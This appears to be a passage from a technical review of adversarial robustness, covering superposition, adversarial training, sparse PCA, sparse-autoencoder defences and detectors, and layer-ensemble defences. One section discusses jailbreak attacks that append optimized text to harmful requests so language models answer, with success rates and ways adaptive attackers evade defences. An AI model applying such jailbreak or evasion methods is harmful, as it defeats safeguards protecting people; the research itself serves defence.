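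Fixing a strong feature in place can have a very different effect on the budget an attacker needs than removing the weak ones. In the earlier linear classifier, with one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones, an attacker with an L∞ budget who could no longer move the strong feature would need only 2% more budget to change the score by the same amount. Without the weak features, the attacker would need 51 times as much. Under an L1 budget, fixing the strong feature would have the larger effect, multiplying the necessary budget by 20, while removing the weak ones would make no difference.

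Removing weakly predictive features should also reduce accuracy, as it does in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Interfering features carry no evidence about the class under attack, but the network may need them for other inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so a network without it has less capacity.

Even a successful defence is only indirect evidence about how attacks succeed. Suppose the smallest successful perturbation has size 1/255 when it acts through weak features and 4/255 when it acts through class-specific features. Removing the weak features would raise the minimum size to 4/255. But making the network four times less sensitive to every feature would also raise it to 4/255, so the increase alone does not show which features the original attack used.

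A defence can also seem to work because it makes damaging perturbations harder to find, even though they still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking when the network's gradient no longer guides the attacker. They need adaptive attacks to rule it out.

### Adversarial training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training to test whether making a network more robust reduces its superposition. They again used their toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but took half of the training loss from clean inputs and half from inputs attacked much as before. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were less vulnerable. The attacks used the trained network's own gradient but took only one step, so an attack with more steps might have found more damaging perturbations.

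The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so something besides the number of features must have changed. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features changed. They suggest that ordinary training reduces interference on typical inputs, while adversarial training reduces it on worst-case inputs. Adversarial training would therefore penalise overlaps that rarely matter on ordinary inputs.

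Gorton and Lewis could not count the features in real networks, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a stand-in for superposition. They used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A budget of 3 is roughly the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 2/255. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They infer that those networks had less superposition, because an SAE has more to represent when a layer holds more features.

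Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the error, but adversarial training might also confine the activations to fewer directions. If one network's activations varied equally along 400 perpendicular directions and another's along 100, an SAE limited to 32 active features would capture a larger share of the variation in the second network, even if neither had any superposition. Rescaling each activation to the same spread, as Gorton and Lewis did, does not remove this difference, because activations can still rise and fall together.

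Other details weaken the ResNet result. Gorton and Lewis judged each network's robustness by the budget used in its training rather than by attacking it. They print the stage widths of ResNet-50, which leaves some doubt about which network they measured. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also reports that adversarial training can add features to a layer, which counts against the result. The evidence linking robustness to superposition is therefore good for the toy networks but tentative for the real ones.

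The predicted loss of accuracy appears in practice. Nie and colleagues tested TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP further trained on attacked ImageNet pictures. Over 16 datasets, average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 63.6% for the original CLIP to 43.6% for TeCoA and 50.1% for FARE. Under PGD attacks at 1/255, TeCoA kept 42.3% and FARE 48.9%, while the original kept 1.0%. Some of the loss on clean pictures is probably forgetting, since the extra training used only ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA lost 7.6 points, which is closer to the loss due to robustness alone.

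### Which features adversarial training discards

If adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping features, the dropped features might show what attacks had been using. Elimadi examined this in the same toy network at four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90, counting a feature as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. At every level, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones. The dropped features also had higher average interference than the retained ones. The retained features' average was close to −1, which is the value for a feature with one exact opposite and no other overlaps.

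Several problems with this comparison weaken its apparent support for the superposition account. Elimadi chose this range of sparsity because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there, so the consistency is partly a result of that choice. The printed formula for interference, WWᵀ, compares the 20 dimensions with one another, although the text describes a comparison of features. The vector for a dropped feature is almost zero, but Elimadi scales the vectors to a standard length before measuring their overlaps. The result for a dropped feature may reflect leftover weights that had hardly any effect on the trained network.

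The measure also adds overlaps with their signs. A feature with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5 gets a total of zero, the same as a feature with no overlaps, although an attacker could exploit both overlaps by raising one neighbour and lowering the other.

In a second experiment, Elimadi decided beforehand which features would be fragile by multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity, whereas ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels. Total interference was again positive for the dropped features and negative for the retained ones.

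The sizes of the features alone could explain this striking match. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 over this range of sparsity. No small feature exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could create or erase about 20 of them at once. Representing features that an attacker can change so easily is of little use to a network, whether or not they interfere with anything. Repeating the experiment with 100 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own, would separate the two explanations.

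Once the 70 small features are gone, the remaining 30 fit easily into 20 dimensions, which can hold 40 features in opposite pairs. The average near −1 may therefore result from dropping the others rather than cause it. The network has no classes, so the experiment cannot test either sense of "weakly related". Elimadi used the same one-step attack in training and reports which features survived, but not how well the networks then resisted an adaptive attack.

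### Sparse projections of pixels

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared two ways of compressing a picture before a small network classifies it. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with a shorter list of features, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are chosen to preserve as much of the variation between pictures as possible. Sparse PCA is similar but forces most of the weights to zero, which limits how many pixels each component depends on. On MNIST, each sparse component used 39 of the 784 pixels, or about 5%.

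Sparse components might help because an L∞ attacker can move them less. Suppose a component's weights have an L2 length of 1. If it weights all 784 pixels equally, the attacker can move it by √784 × ε, or 28ε. If it reads only 39 pixels, the attacker can move it by at most √39 × ε, or about 6.2ε. An L2 attacker can move either component by ε, so the advantage of sparse components should be larger under L∞ than under L2.

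The experimental results matched this prediction. Under FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy on MNIST fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The gap was smaller under L2 budgets, and on MNIST the two methods performed about equally against small L2 perturbations.

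Steunou and colleagues also proved an exact guarantee for a linear classifier that uses the components. Let W be the table of pixel weights, u the classifier's weights on the components and m its margin, the distance of the score from the decision threshold in favour of the right answer. No perturbation changes the answer if its L∞ size is below

m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights that the classifier effectively gives to the pixels. This sum also determines how much damage FGSM does to a linear classifier. Sparse components help if they reduce the sum without reducing the margin, but they are not guaranteed to do so. Two hundred components that each use 39 pixels have 7,800 connections, about ten per pixel, so a classifier that uses all the components may depend on as many pixels as before.

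Steunou and colleagues attacked the compression step and the classifier together, with up to 40 gradient steps. Linear compression does not hide the gradient, so gradient masking is less of a concern here than with many defences. They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and found a smaller advantage for sparse PCA. They did not design an attack specifically for their defence.

The trial supports the part of the diffuse account that concerns pixels, since a feature that adds up many small pixel changes is easy to move. It does not show how many features an attack then uses. The expected loss of accuracy on clean pictures did not appear, as both methods scored nearly the same, but handwritten digits and a choice between two very different classes may be too easy to reveal it. The budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.20, and only the smallest is close to 2/255.

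### A sparse bottleneck in language models

An SAE can be used to defend a model as well as to study it. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) placed one inside each of six language models, so that the later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The reconstruction leaves out small changes that fail to activate a feature, so it should block attacks if they rely on many such changes.

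The attacks added text to a harmful request to make the model answer it instead of refusing. The SAE reduced the median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05% for the attack that used the model's gradient to search for this text, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the one that searched without the gradient.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker tuned the text to the defended model. The table of medians describes tuned attacks, but a figure caption gives the same numbers for text tuned to the undefended model and then transferred. In the full results for the attack without gradients, the reported 9.7% matches the tuned median, while the transferred median is 10.15%. For the attack with gradients, the reported 19.05% is closer to the tuned median of 20.0% than to the transferred median of 13.9%. Saiyed and colleagues therefore did try an adaptive attack, at least in the sense of searching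 through the SAE.

The table shows the percentage success rates of the attack that uses gradients. The second column of figures gives the share of harmful requests that the defended model answered when no text was added to them.

| Model | Undefended, tuned attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, transferred attack | Defended, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
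| Gemma 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| LLaMA 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

In both LLaMA models, the tuned attack did worse than the transferred one and worse than no attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the transferred text or leave the request unchanged, so these two tuned searches missed better options. Saiyed and colleagues deny that gradient masking explains their results, because gradients pass through the SAE, but those gradients can still be a poor guide. An inactive SAE feature has a gradient of zero, which gives the search no information about whether a larger change would activate it.

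Their measurements also suggest that the search made poor progress. In LLaMA 8B, the similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the SAE in place, and the attack's final loss was 31% higher. They describe this as stagnation. When they tripled the number of steps, text tuned to the defended LLaMA 8B succeeded against the undefended model 64% of the time, up from 24%. That comparison doesn't show how often the longer search succeeded against the defended model itself, which is the most relevant case.

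Obstructed gradients probably do not explain the whole gain. With the best of the three options for each defended model, the median success rate is 25%, less than half the 53% for the tuned attack on the undefended models. The search also found useful text in some cases. For example, text tuned to the defended LLaMA 70B worked 42.7% of the time on the undefended version but only 5.5% of the time on the defended one.

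The attack without gradients was a weak test, so the fall in its success rate seems to give only limited independent support. On average it succeeded 20.4% of the time against the undefended models, which answered 30.9% of the same requests with no attack. The SAE reduced that no-attack rate to 16.0%, so part of its effect is a general change in how the models respond to harmful requests, unrelated to blocking a perturbation.

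Sparser SAEs gave more protection. In Gemma 9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% with about 310. The diffuse account predicts this if the sparser SAE discards more of the small changes. But a sparser SAE also reconstructs the activations less accurately, which could disrupt any attack tuned precisely to the original model. Saiyed and colleagues used only transferred attacks in this comparison, so they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the sparser SAEs.

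The paper also reports that attack texts activate a shared set of features. The most active features of two attack texts overlapped by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 for an attack text and a random text. But two random texts overlapped by 0.33, so attack texts were hardly more alike than random texts. This is only weak evidence that attacks depend on a small common set of features.

These attacks are also not restricted to small perturbations in the way that image attacks are, since added text can change the activations a great deal. The trial is therefore more relevant to sparse bottlenecks as a defence than to small perturbations.

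### Detecting attacks from a selected group of features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses an SAE to detect attacks without trying to block them. The method, SAEgis, works on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. It scores each of 32,768 SAE features on a picture, and the score rises with the feature's peak strength and the number of places where it is active. It then keeps the 256 features whose average score increases most from clean pictures to attacked ones.

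To check a new picture, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 are active at each position and averages the counts. It raises an alarm if the average is higher than for 98% of a set of clean pictures. When it combined three layers and was tested on the same kinds of pictures and attacks as those used for selection, SAEgis caught 97.0% of attacked pictures, and 97.7% of its alarms were correct.

Attacked pictures activate more of the selected features but not more features overall, because the SAE always keeps exactly 64 active at each position. Every feature that an attack activates therefore replaces another. In ResNet-18, by contrast, total counts rose.

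The result can be read as support for either account. Detection became reliable only with at least 128 features, which fits the diffuse account. But 256 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, and many of the same features respond to attacks on both photographs and medical images, which fits the narrow account. Neither argument settles the matter, because the researchers chose the features for their response to attacks and did not measure whether they caused the errors. A detector may also need many features because each one is an unreliable sign of an attack on its own.

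The overlap between datasets makes one version of the narrow account less likely. Features selected on ordinary photographs detected at least 90% of attacked medical images when SAEgis combined three layers. Features specific to the classes in the photographs would be unlikely to work so well on medical images. The selected features may instead respond to the texture of the perturbation, regardless of how it affects the model's answer.

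Results with different attacks support the same conclusion. The researchers selected features using an older attack and tested whether they could detect a newer one. On one set of photographs, features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model detected 35% of the new attacks, while features from the first vision layer detected 91%. The researchers suggest that early layers respond to fine textures common to many attacks, while effects in later layers differ more between attacks. The test sets included no pictures with random noise as a control.

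The SAE's reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and attacked pictures, so the SAE did not fail in any obvious way. This is mildly reassuring for studies that use SAEs to examine attacks. A simpler detector that compared the model's full activations with the averages for clean and attacked pictures did slightly better than SAEgis on familiar data, so the signal is not confined to sparse features. SAEgis did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

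The paper tests the detector on attacks it had not seen, but not on any designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker would try to fool the model while keeping the activation of the 256 features low. Those features would be by-products of ordinary attacks if this required little increase in perturbation size, and closer to a necessary part of them if it required a large increase.

### Correcting pictures with their coarse structure

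Nie and colleagues built a defence for CLIP, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), on their finding that attacked pictures depend on fine detail. CSR blurs the picture and compares CLIP's summaries of the blurred and original versions. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the picture unchanged. Otherwise it uses three gradient steps to find a perturbation, of up to 4/255 per pixel value, that moves the picture's summary towards that of the blurred version and away from that of the original.

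Across the 16 datasets, CSR raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 58.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.7 points, because the defence leaves most of them unchanged. A plain blur applied to every picture gave 34.5% accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 6.9 points. Removing fine detail therefore raises accuracy under attack and lowers it on clean pictures, as one would expect if attacks use weakly predictive features. But a blur also removes class-specific details, so the narrow account can explain the same figures.

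Some of CSR's results are suspiciously good. On the aircraft dataset, it classified 31.2% of attacked pictures correctly but only 22.7% of clean ones. On the six general datasets, its accuracy was 69.8% under a ten-step attack at 1/255 but 78.0% under a fifty-step attack at 4/255, which allowed perturbations four times as large.

The likely reason is that the attack reveals the true label. An attacker who uses the true label moves the summary away from it. CSR then moves the summary away from where the attacker left it, which is roughly back towards the true label. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that attacked pictures contain information about the direction of the decision boundary. Attacks with other aims reduced accuracy more, as this explanation implies. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR kept 60.3% accuracy when PGD pushed a picture away from its matching text, 46.9% when it aimed at a chosen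 wrong class and 49.7% when it used no label.

An adaptive attacker could anticipate the correction and alter the picture so that moving away from its summary leads to another wrong class. The main tests do not include such an attack, but they do include AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, under which CSR kept 66.4% on the general datasets at 4/255. They also include the attack that changes a picture's colours as a whole, under which CSR kept only 3.7% because it depends on attackers using fine detail.

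### Agreement between layers

If an attack builds up through the network, the earlier layers may still contain evidence for the right answer when the last layer has changed its classification. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog. In 2024 they proposed a defence that uses this, called Ensemble everything everywhere. It classifies several blurred and noisy copies of a picture at once and combines predictions from several layers. An attacker would then have to change the predictions of many layers together, which should be difficult if each relies on different features.

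The defence did well against standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradient. Attacks that accounted for both reduced its accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

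The dog-like evidence survived in the intermediate layers because the original attacks could succeed without removing it. Once the final answer depended on those layers, attackers could change enough of the layers' predictions to change the answer, within the same perturbation limit. The early probes for the lemon may also have stayed flat because the attack could succeed without changing them.
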